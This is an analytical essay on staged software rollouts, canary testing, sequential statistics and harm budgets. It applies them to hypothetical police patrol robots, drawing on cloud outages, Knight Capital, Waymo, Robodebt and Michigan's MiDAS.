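Few operators would accept that, and their objection would be reasonable. Suppose the next update is a good one that halves wrongful force. Each day the force delays it, a tenth of a case occurs that the update would have prevented, so a 60-day wait leads to about six. If good updates are much more common than terrible ones, a long wait for every update could do more harm than it prevents. It would be better to shorten the lag, for instance by having somebody review every use of force on the day it happens, which would help with both good and bad updates.

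In practice, people decide much of this by habit. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, a paper on retrained machine-learning models, proposes testing comparison periods and rollback margins by experiment instead of treating them as "fixed operational folklore".

### Checking every hour without more false alarms

An operator wants to check the canary constantly to keep the exposure short, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate wrongly rejects one harmless update in 20. If the operator repeats it every hour for a week, there are 168 chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one climbs far above 5 per cent. *AdapBench (2026)*, which describes a system for testing the speed of cloud software, says the guarantee "collapses under peeking".

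A *sequential test* allows any number of looks because it requires stronger evidence at each one. It can be understood as a game in which the operator starts with one pound and bets against the claim that the update is harmless, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one pound into 20 is at most one in 20, however long she plays. So she can look as often as she likes, and if she raises an alarm only when the pound has become 20, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. AdapBench uses bets of this kind directly.

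For the police robots, the winnings are the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the bad rate explains the data than the old rate does. After t days and k cases in the canary, the ratio is

100ᵏ × e^(−0.198t)

Each case multiplies the winnings by 100, and each day without a case reduces them by about 18 per cent. A first case on day five brings the winnings to 37 pounds, which triggers the alarm immediately. If the first case comes on day 12, the winnings are only about nine pounds, and the operator must wait for a second case. A city might reasonably choose to stop at the first case whenever it comes. With a harmless update, that rule would cause a false alarm in only 3 per cent of 15-day canaries. Sequential tests are more useful for more common, milder events, such as complaints or needless stops, where a few cases prove nothing.

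Uber's framework uses a variant called the mixture sequential probability ratio test. An operator rarely knows in advance how bad an update might be, so the test averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible differences. Zhao and colleagues tried it on a week of real data, checking it every hour. They split users at random into two groups with the same software, so any alarm was false. The basic test raised too many alarms because it treats all observations as independent, even though several trips or clicks often come from the same person.

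To solve this, they divided the users of each version into ten groups, recalculated the average with each group left out in turn, and used the spread of the ten results to measure the real uncertainty. The false-alarm rate then stayed below 5 per cent. A police force would need a similar correction, because one robot may meet the same people on the same corner every night.

A bad update may raise no alarm if the sample is too small. Uber's framework therefore has a separate rule for when to enlarge the rollout, and Zhao and colleagues compared three such rules. The first follows a fixed timetable. The second sets the next stage to collect enough data to detect a difference of a given size. The third expands the rollout as fast as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding a tolerable loss at about 10 per cent.

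Uber ran each rule 200 times on real data with an artificial fault that changed the measured rate by about 5 per cent. The third rule found the fault soonest, after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for a slow timetable. It was no safer than the slow timetable, since both exceeded the tolerable loss in 12 per cent of runs, but a faster timetable did so in 22 per cent. These times would not apply to the police robots. The event Uber measured happened in about 70 per cent of sessions, so a few thousand users gave plenty of evidence, whereas even the faulty robots use force wrongly in only 0.01 per cent of encounters.

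*Anytime Validity is Free (2025)* shows that a test can allow early looks without becoming less likely to detect a real difference, contrary to what many statisticians have assumed. The method works with any ordinary test that gives its result after a set number of observations, such as 100. At each earlier point, an operator can calculate the probability that the test will end in an alarm, given the data so far and assuming no real difference. The sequence of these probabilities is itself a valid sequential test, and it ends with the same result as the original. The operator can therefore monitor continuously and still have the full power of the ordinary test at the end.

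Delayed harm is a harder problem, because a new version may change how soon the harm appears as well as how much there is. Suppose the old robots leave bruises, which people report the next day, while the new ones damage nerves in the wrist, which doctors diagnose two months later. For two months the new robots would look safer. Lindon and Kallus (2026) simulated a commercial case with the same structure in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*. Customers who saw a new version bought sooner but spent less, so it looked better at first but turned out worse.

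One method estimates how many events would have happened by now if every machine had received the new version, and how many if none had. The estimates stay valid however often the operator checks them. In a real canary test, half of the devices ran a new version with a memory fault, which can crash one device within minutes and another only after hours, depending on use. The method detected the increase in crashes almost immediately.

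It worked because some crashes came early. The method does not predict harm that has not yet appeared, and no statistical test can detect on day 10 a problem that first appears on day 60. Lindon and Kallus suggest that in many cases operators should keep monitoring until they have observed every unit for a period set in advance.

### A budget for harm

The calculations so far take the size of each stage as given and ask how much harm results. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, work in the other direction. The operator first fixes a budget B, the largest total loss it will accept over the whole rollout, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The method then chooses the size of each stage so that

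P(total loss > B) ≤ δ

The method divides δ, the overall risk limit, among the stages. With ten stages and an overall limit of 5 per cent, each stage may add a risk of about 0.5 per cent. After each stage, the method updates its estimates of the new version's effect and of how much of the budget is left. It then picks the largest next group that keeps the risk within the limit, up to half of all users. If the first results are good, the groups grow quickly. If no group is small enough, the method sets the group size to zero, which stops the rollout.

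In 5,000 simulated rollouts with δ set at 5 per cent, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2 per cent of the time. That result held for several kinds of data, including data with occasional extreme values. The method failed, as its designers expected, when the new version became more harmful with each stage. It predicts the next stage from the earlier ones, so a fault that grows with the number of machines, or that appears only in winter, could push the loss over the budget.

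A cruder version for the police robots supposes that the city will accept no more than five wrongful uses of force from a bad update, and wants to be 95 per cent sure of staying within that limit even if the update is as bad as the one above. The expected number of cases must then be at most about 2.6, which allows roughly 1,300 robot-days before any results come in. The city could run 100 robots for 13 days or 1,000 robots for just over a day. If cases take 60 days to surface, it could run only 21 robots, because it would learn nothing until day 60. The method of Li, Mao and Bojinov would have the same problem, since it needs the results of each stage before it can choose the size of the next.

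Bishop and colleagues use a related idea to control the growth of a fleet of driverless cars. They calculate how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, and call this distance the *confidence horizon*. They do this without trying to prove that the cars have an extremely low accident rate. Every safe mile extends the horizon, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner, so a manufacturer or regulator can slow the fleet's growth to keep the risk within the limit.

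### Could anyone set a budget of wrongful injuries?

The methods from LinkedIn and Uber measure business losses. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a limit that avoids losing trips from more than 1,000 users. A company may decide for itself how many trips it is willing to lose, but a police force that sets a limit of five wrongful injuries is accepting physical harm to other people.

A strict budget of zero, which one could argue is the right number, would rule out every update because no update is certain to be harmless. It would also rule out the old software, which injures about 73 people a year in the example. A city that deploys such robots has accepted some injuries, even if it hasn't written down how many.

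Any rollout schedule implies a risk budget, even if nobody set one. Li, Mao and Bojinov compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, whose data scientists had set no explicit budget, and found that the schedule roughly matched one their method would have produced from a particular budget. They suggest that one can work backwards from a schedule to the risk it implies. Writing that risk down would at least let people object to it. By this reasoning, a police force that copies Uber's five-day example has accepted about 26 wrongful uses of force if the update turns out to be a hundred times worse, and over a thousand if complaints take two months.

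A better objection to such a budget is that it can let one person's gain cancel another's loss. The LinkedIn method, in its basic form, adds up the net effect on all users, so an update that prevents ten injuries and causes five new ones would use none of the budget. The five people could fairly object that they never agreed to this. The method allows other definitions of loss, and a budget for force would have to count wrongful injuries without subtracting benefits elsewhere. It would also need a limit for each district, or the operator could use up the whole budget in one neighbourhood.

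Public authorities already set numerical limits on deadly risks. American and European civil aviation rules set the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour. That limit is so low that regulators expect no such failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, whereas an operator might well use up a budget of five injuries. For software, Western regulators accept evidence of good development practice rather than statistical proof of the figure, because nobody could fly enough test hours. Passengers also choose to fly and benefit from the flight, while people stopped by a robot in the street usually did not choose the encounter.

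Bishop and colleagues expect manufacturers, regulators, insurers and investors to use their calculations, but they don't list the people whom the machines might hurt. An operator shouldn't set the budget alone, since it gains from a fast rollout and suffers few of the injuries. An elected council or a regulator could set the budget after a public hearing, and the operator could then choose stages that stay within it. Whoever sets the budget would also have to decide who counts the cases, because a force that confirms its own wrongful injuries can stay within any budget by confirming fewer of them.

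## Which bad changes get through a staged rollout?

A canary limits the harm from a bad change only if the change reaches the canary first and the fault appears there. In several large outages, one of those conditions did not hold. Sometimes staging *failed* because the bad change passed the checks at every stage. Sometimes people or software *bypassed* staging and sent the change to the whole fleet by another route. Sometimes staging was *irrelevant* because no new change caused the harm.

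### Faults that stay hidden during the rollout

Google checks each request to its cloud services against the customer's quota and other policies, using a program called Service Control that runs separately in each region. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new type of quota check and released it region by region. The new code would crash if it read a policy with blank fields, but only a certain kind of policy triggered the code, and no such policy existed yet. Every region therefore looked healthy throughout the rollout.

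Two weeks later, on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google copies policy data to all regions within seconds, so Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Engineers had built an off switch, which they called a red button, for the new check. They found the cause within ten minutes and had switched the check off everywhere within 40. In the largest regions, however, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

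Staging failed to expose the faulty code, and the data that triggered the fault bypassed staging. Google promised to spread such data gradually and to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that starts switched off. A flag would probably not have exposed the fault in staging, because even with the flag on, the fault would not have appeared until the code read a policy with blank fields. Google believes it would have, since engineers would have enabled the new check for internal projects first. But if they had finished enabling it everywhere before 12 June, the outage would probably have happened anyway. Spreading the data gradually is the better remedy because it stages the data that triggers the fault.

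A configuration change can also switch off a flag by mistake. Google Cloud (2025) reports that this happened on 19 May, a few weeks before the big outage, and disrupted some services for almost nine hours.

In Microsoft's outage of 29 October 2025, the data that triggered the failure did go through the stages. Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, sent new customer settings worldwide in five to ten minutes, through a series of stages with health checks. Each server loaded the new settings, reported success, and deleted the old ones later. A bug in the deletion step crashed the servers after every check had passed, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*.

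Microsoft's servers now finish all the processing before they report success, so a crash should show up within ten seconds at each stage. The company also lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes, but planned to shorten it again after adding a safeguard called the Food Taster, a separate process on every server that loads new settings before the programs carrying traffic do. Microsoft has since reported that its work on spreading settings safely is complete. The Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it would miss a fault that only a particular kind of traffic triggers.

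In a fleet of patrol robots, a faulty rule for enforcing curfews would have no effect during a canary run if no curfew was in force. Every robot would then apply the faulty rule on the first evening the mayor declared a curfew.

### Changes that count as data

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. In 2024 it tested new versions of the software extensively, but it sent out files describing suspicious behaviour without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as "configuration data", not code. On 19 July 2024 one of them crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals, as KL and colleagues recount.

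The fault had been there since February. One part of the program expected 21 inputs, while another supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The file of 19 July required a specific value, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. A validation program had approved the file, but it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

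In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) says it released the file based on tests in March, trust in the validator and the success of earlier files. But the file used an input that the earlier files had never used, so their success was no evidence about that input.

These files used to bypass staging. CrowdStrike now releases them in stages, with a bake time (a wait to watch for faults) after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. But the files are meant to counter new attacks, and machines that wait for a file go without its protection. Some threat data can still wait, and Microsoft updates Front Door's attack signatures daily, in several stages, with a bake time of more than 12 hours.

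Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its software uses a machine-learning model to tell people from bots, and the model relies on a file listing the traits to examine. A database query produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine. A change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate entries, which pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that read it failed.

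The database change was itself rolled out gradually, which made the problem harder to diagnose. For a while the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare (2025) says its engineers first suspected an attack. They distributed a good file three hours after the first errors.

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers turned it off through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. They used a killswitch for misbehaving rules that nobody had ever applied to a rule of this type, and it exposed a years-old bug in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software. According to Cloudflare's second report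 (2025), the failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic.

Engineers staged the protective change, but the switch that caused the outage bypassed staging. Turning something off is also a change, and operators tend to do it in a hurry. The fast channel also let the correction reach the whole network in about a minute once engineers reversed the setting.

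In 2026 Cloudflare completed reforms that included a new system called Snapstone. It packages settings and data files, releases them in stages with health checks, and reverses them automatically if a check fails. A machine that cannot read a new file now keeps using the old one where possible. Otherwise it lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever Cloudflare's engineers judged less harmful for that product. Cloudflare says that its internal settings no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". Snapstone can stage any setting, but only after a team has recognised that setting as dangerous and added it to the system.

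People can also bypass a staged channel. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger Front Door outage, Microsoft's protection system correctly blocked some incompatible data. Engineers cleaning up by hand then overrode the block, and the data caused failures, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends such clean-ups through the same stages as other changes.

A police or military operator might treat a new watchlist, a map of restricted areas or a rule of engagement (an order about when force is allowed) as data and send it to every unit at once. Such a file can change whom the machines use force on, even though the code stays the same. The operator would have a good reason to send it quickly, since a day-old list of armed suspects may be useless.

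### Old and new versions running together

During a staged rollout, two versions run side by side, which is dangerous if they interpret the same input differently. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, the SEC.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. To take part in a new trading scheme, the company added code to this program and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight.

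When the scheme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customer orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

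Knight's staff then tried to roll back the change by removing the new code from the seven working servers. The old software was safe only if it received no flagged orders, and those orders kept arriving, so the seven servers started running Power Peg as well.

Staging failed here. Knight released the new code over several days, but the orders that would use it did not arrive until the last day, so the early stages could show very little. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on this late warning.

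The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. That check would find a server somebody had missed by accident. But in any staged rollout, some servers are meant to lack the new code for a while, and a reused flag would be just as dangerous on those. The SEC also faulted Knight for not automatically limiting the total it could trade, and for not comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it. These controls would have limited the loss whatever its cause, though only after some bad trades. The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, trading limits and response to incidents.

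Version mixing also contributed to Microsoft's outage of 29 October. The faulty data came from a sequence of customer changes processed by two different versions of Front Door's management software. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out a new version of that software, so a mixture is common. A slower rollout gives engineers more time to notice a fault, but the two versions also have longer to interact. Because the bad settings had passed every stage, the system had saved them as the "last known good" copy, which it would normally restore in a rollback.

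Some changes destroy information that a rollback needs. In February 2026, as part of its reforms, Cloudflare automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. A badly written query returned every customer's address blocks, not just those awaiting removal, and the program began deleting them. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that an engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. The damage was limited because the program worked through the list gradually, but restoring everything took another four hours, partly because some customers' settings had also disappeared from Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare plans to automatically halt changes that spread too fast or too widely, but a slow, narrow deletion would still get through.

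Suppose patrol robots respond to the signal "amber" by detaining a person if they have the old software, and by watching the person if they have the new software. Halfway through the rollout, a dispatcher who sent "amber" would make half the fleet detain people, and a rollback would make the other half do the same.

### Harm that appears only at scale

On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on its hundreds of clusters. The service made every machine send requests to its cluster's control software, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster 100 times larger has 10,000 times the load. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that the test cluster had no trouble but most of the large ones failed.

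The failure was also delayed. Programs in a cluster need the control software to look up one another's addresses, but they kept using saved addresses for up to 20 minutes. The rollout continued during that time and reached every cluster within half an hour of starting. Engineers identified the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the new service, because doing so required the control software that it had overloaded. Full recovery took more than four hours.

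Staging failed because the test cluster was too small and the change spread before symptoms appeared. OpenAI promised slower rollouts that monitor both the services and the control software, tests that deliberately introduce bad changes, and emergency access to overloaded clusters. Even a slow rollout would miss this kind of fault until it reached a large cluster. Updating one large cluster early, like the full region that Grubic and colleagues recommend, would reveal the fault sooner but expose more users. This works only if the load stays within the cluster or region, because a canary cannot reproduce the load on a resource that the whole fleet shares.

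Remote assistance is one such resource for Waymo's driverless taxis. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, and a backlog of requests left some cars waiting and added to the traffic jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the taxis also blocked one another, which is hard to resolve with a system that treats each car as independent.

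Staging was irrelevant because the backlog came from an old rule applied to a larger fleet in a larger emergency, not from new software. Waymo's remedy was to give all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. That should reduce requests in the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could produce a different kind of backlog.

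Suppose each robot in a police force detains a suspect once every ten hours and holds them until a remote officer confirms the arrest, and the officers can handle 600 cases an hour. A canary of 100 robots would send them ten cases an hour and get quick answers. A fleet of 10,000 would send 1,000 an hour, and after three hours robots would be holding 1,200 people still waiting for an officer.

### An adversary who waits

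The incidents so far were accidents, but an attacker could produce the same pattern on purpose. This claim is based on reasoning, not on a documented attack. Google's faulty code did nothing for two weeks and passed every stage. Someone who plants malicious code in an update could choose the delay, or program the code to act only on a certain date or once most machines have it.

The attacker may also know which machines are in the canary group. Microsoft uses the same two regions as canaries each time, and for one of its services Cloudflare updates free customers first. Companies have good reasons for these choices, but malicious code could check where it was running and do nothing harmful there. An outsider wouldn't need to alter the update. A criminal who noticed that robots with the new detector ignored people in reflective jackets could wait to exploit the flaw until the whole fleet had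 the detector.

An adversary can keep the canary from meeting the conditions that the rest of the fleet will meet later, so that staging fails while every measurement looks normal. Choosing a new random canary for each change would make it harder to recognise, and testers could set a machine's clock forward to look for faults that depend on the date. Neither step would reveal a trigger that the attacker controls, such as a pattern on a shirt. In a military fleet, an enemy could discover how to make the new version fire on its own side and wait to use this until the day of an attack.

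### Keeping part of the fleet on an older version

An operator can keep part of the fleet on the previous version as a reserve after updating the rest. If the new version fails, the reserve can keep working or take over. Whether this helps depends on what the operator holds back. The table shows how a reserve would probably have fared in six of the incidents, based on the companies' and the SEC's explanations.

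| Incident | Reserve with older software | Reserve with older data or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June 2025 | Works, if its software dates from before 29 May | Works |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Crashes, unless its software dates from before February | Works |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Keeps running, but scores every visitor as a bot | Works |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Fails, while the newest software works | Works |
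| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Runs Power Peg | Works, if its orders do not carry the reused flag |
| OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | Works | Does not apply |

Keeping a reserve on older software helps only if the older version doesn't have the fault. CrowdStrike had to repair every version of its Windows program released since February 2024, so a customer who always stayed one version behind could still have had the fault. In Cloudflare's December outage, only the older software had the bug, so a reserve running it would have been the part that failed.

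Separately written programs are less likely to share a fault. Cloudflare's newer traffic program, written in a different programming language from the older one, did not have the December bug. But in November both programs read the same oversized file and failed. The newer one returned errors, while the older one kept running and scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people. A patrol robot that failed like the older program would keep working and treat everyone it met as a suspect.

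Holding back data would have helped in more of these cases. Microsoft has moved some of its own critical services to a separate Front Door fleet that runs on day-old settings. A reserve like this protects against faults that appear within a day. Holding back Google's new code for a week would not have been enough, because the fault took two weeks to appear, and by then the reserve would have had the new code too. An adversary who knew the delay could wait longer than that before acting.

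A reserve of machines kept on an older version also doesn't help when the whole fleet depends on something outside the software. Waymo cars running last month's version would have joined the same queue for remote assistance.

Reserves also have drawbacks. The old version keeps any security holes that the new one closes, and the operator has to run two versions permanently and risks mixing them, as Knight did when it was ruined. In a police force, the reserve machines would keep using force wrongly at the old rate after an update had reduced that rate elsewhere. If the reserve always patrolled the same districts, the people living there would get every improvement last.

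## Do staged rollouts carry over to machines that use force on people?

A staged rollout limits harm only under certain conditions. Cloud companies seldom mention them, because an online service usually meets them all:

- Harm shows quickly. A failed upload appears in the figures within minutes.
- The operator wants to know about it, since failures drive customers away.
- The operator can undo it. After a rollback, the user tries the upload again.
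- The canary resembles the rest of the fleet closely enough to predict how the rest will behave.
- The people exposed have accepted the risk, at least by choosing to use the service.
- Waiting is affordable. Most users can do without a new feature for a week.

All of these assumptions are weaker for the patrol robots with the new threat detector. A man whom a robot wrongly seized may not complain for weeks, and the police may prefer not to hear from him. Rolling back the software will not heal his injured arm. People in the canary district may dress differently from people elsewhere or be warier of the police, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to go first. If the new detector does recognise more guns, each week of delay may also lead to someone's death.

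### Robotaxis as the favourable case

Of the machines with a long public record on safety, driverless taxis are the most similar to a police robot fleet. They are heavy, share software, can kill, and move among pedestrians who never chose to be near them.

Waymo, which began as a Google research project in 2009, expands its service one city at a time. It opened to the public first in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a smaller scale, Austin in 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gives these dates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an account of its own study.

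According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), each new version of the driving software needs a formal decision that it is ready, as does any major hardware change, move from supervised to driverless operation, or large extension of the conditions in which the cars may drive. The decision applies to a particular vehicle in a particular setting, so approval in one city does not automatically cover another.

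Much of the checking happens before release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs candidate software through simulated scenarios, counts the collisions and serious injuries, and compares the totals with preset criteria. Waymo also repeats some scenarios on a test track with the same software to check whether the simulator's results match.

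Waymo's results so far are good. The company's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and it raised the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The company used crash reports that federal regulators require and publish, so outsiders can check its count. The insurers' institute separately studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

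But those figures compare the cars with human drivers, not new software with old, so they can't show how much harm the staging prevented. At Waymo's present rate, an injury crash happens about once in 1.5 million miles. A canary that drove 100,000 miles would probably have none even if the new version doubled the rate. The canary can catch gross faults, but the simulations have to catch the rest.

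There is fairly encouraging evidence that results in one place predict results in another. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so each city would have been a reasonable guide to the others. But this was an easy version of the problem, because the data cover only urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

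Staged rollouts suit robotaxis mainly because a crash is easy to recognise and hard to hide. The car's sensors record it, the other driver has a damaged car and an insurer, and American regulators have required companies to report such crashes since 2021. The company also agrees with everyone else that a crash is bad. But when a robot grips a man's arm, the police may count it as a success even if he considers it a harm.

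Even robotaxi companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Similarly, if a police force reported every use of force but not the number of encounters, outsiders could not calculate how often encounters led to force.

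### Robodebt

Governments have already automated coercion on a large scale, without robots. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. Debt collectors pursued those who did not pay, and the government could take their tax refunds.

The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly, often over the whole year. Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits in the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging turns her wages into 500 dollars in each of 26 fortnights. The system then counts 500 dollars of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits,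 and the department demands some of the benefits back.

Officials had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that in 2014 the department's analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand. Lawyers at another department, Social Services, warned that the method might not be consistent with the law.

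A pilot in May and June 2015 covered 1,000 people and then another 1,600. About 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far above the rate assumed in the budget. Under the scheme, failing to respond led to a debt. Officials drafted a brief on these results for the head of the department but never gave it to her in writing.

In July 2016 the department began a limited release of the online system, the last part of which involved about 1,000 people. In September it started sending 20,000 notices a week. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilot before this step. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system also sometimes deleted income people had declared and counted some earnings twice. The rollout was nominally staged, but the department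 did not base the size of each stage on the results of the one before.

Scott Britton, an official who helped develop the scheme, told investigators that he had resisted the full launch until he went on leave. While away, he learned that the pilot had ended and the system had gone live with many unfixed faults. His evidence appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

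Complaints about welfare debts and data matching almost tripled in December 2016, and newspapers ran many stories about people who owed nothing. In early January 2017 Karen Harfield, the manager responsible for the rollout, suggested declaring a major incident and re-examining the scheme's assumptions. By her account, her superior angrily refused and ordered her to do as she was told. By late January the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

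The harm was therefore visible to the department within months of the full launch, but people outside it who might have forced a stop received misleading information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled that inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

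Appeals did not correct the problem either. Some tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging.

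The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised only in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone that November, more than three years after the full launch. Most of the damage came after the warnings. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five came after the harm was public. The later reviews were somewhat less automatic, since the department had added a manual step before averaging.

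Financial harm is about the easiest kind to undo, but undoing it was still slow. The government repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.75 billion in debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a court approved a further 475 million in compensation in June 2026, more than six years after the scheme stopped. The Royal Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

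### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with accusations of fraud. In October 2013 it switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could decide without human involvement that a claimant had cheated. By August 2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

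This error rate applies to cases the computer decided (Associated Press, 2017). The state also reviewed about 28,000 further fraud findings in which people had played some part, according to the magazine Government Technology. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by early May 2017 the state had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had re-examined that year. Involving people may have reduced the error rate, but it was still close to one in two.

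MiDAS ran without human backup for 22 months, according to Government Technology. The people it accused had little chance to report its errors. They had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds, and the state's auditor found that the agency had never notified many of them. Michigan Public (2016) reported that only 8 per cent of the findings that were appealed were upheld.

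Other signals were harder to interpret. The queue of appeals grew to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, but a graph in the audit that FOX 17 (2016) describes shows it growing from June 2013, before MiDAS started. An official could therefore have blamed the queue on something else.

A canary might not have helped. If Michigan had tried MiDAS in one county and compared it with the others, the agency would have seen far more fraud findings there. Because its job is to catch fraud, it could easily have taken this for an improvement. A police force that judged its patrol robots by the number of armed people they seized would make the same mistake by counting the umbrella carriers as successes.

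Both systems also took a failure to reply as confirmation of debt or fraud. A person who had moved house and never saw the letter was therefore counted as a correct result. Cloud operators, by contrast, count a server that stops answering as a failed server. Outsiders saw signs of trouble at Robodebt within months, but the Solicitor-General's authoritative advice came three years after the full launch. Michigan's 93 per cent error rate became public more than three years after MiDAS started. In both cases the agency that benefited from the accusations also sent the notices, counted the replies and explained the figures.

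Trials of coercive systems can find faults. Australia's small early tests found them in 2014 and again in 2015, but the only people who received the results in time wanted the scheme to go ahead.

Patrol robots would at least record more than a letter does, since their cameras would film each encounter. A city could have the robots report each use of force, and the total number of encounters, directly to an outside body, much as robotaxi companies report crashes to a regulator. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body would make it harder for a police force to hide wrongful seizures, though it would still have to decide which seizures were wrongful.

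### Who should meet the new version first?

A company can test a website change on its own employees first, but a police force would learn little from testing its robots only on police officers, so it eventually has to choose a district where the robots will stop members of the public.

A canary gathers evidence faster in a heavily policed district. In the earlier example, a canary of 100 robots with 20 encounters each a day needed 15 days to complete 30,000 clean encounters. In a district where each robot has 100 encounters a day, it would need only three. The fastest test therefore falls on the residents whom police already stop most often. Those residents can't opt out the way someone who distrusts driverless taxis can by taking the bus, because walking away from a patrol robot gives it a reason to grip them.

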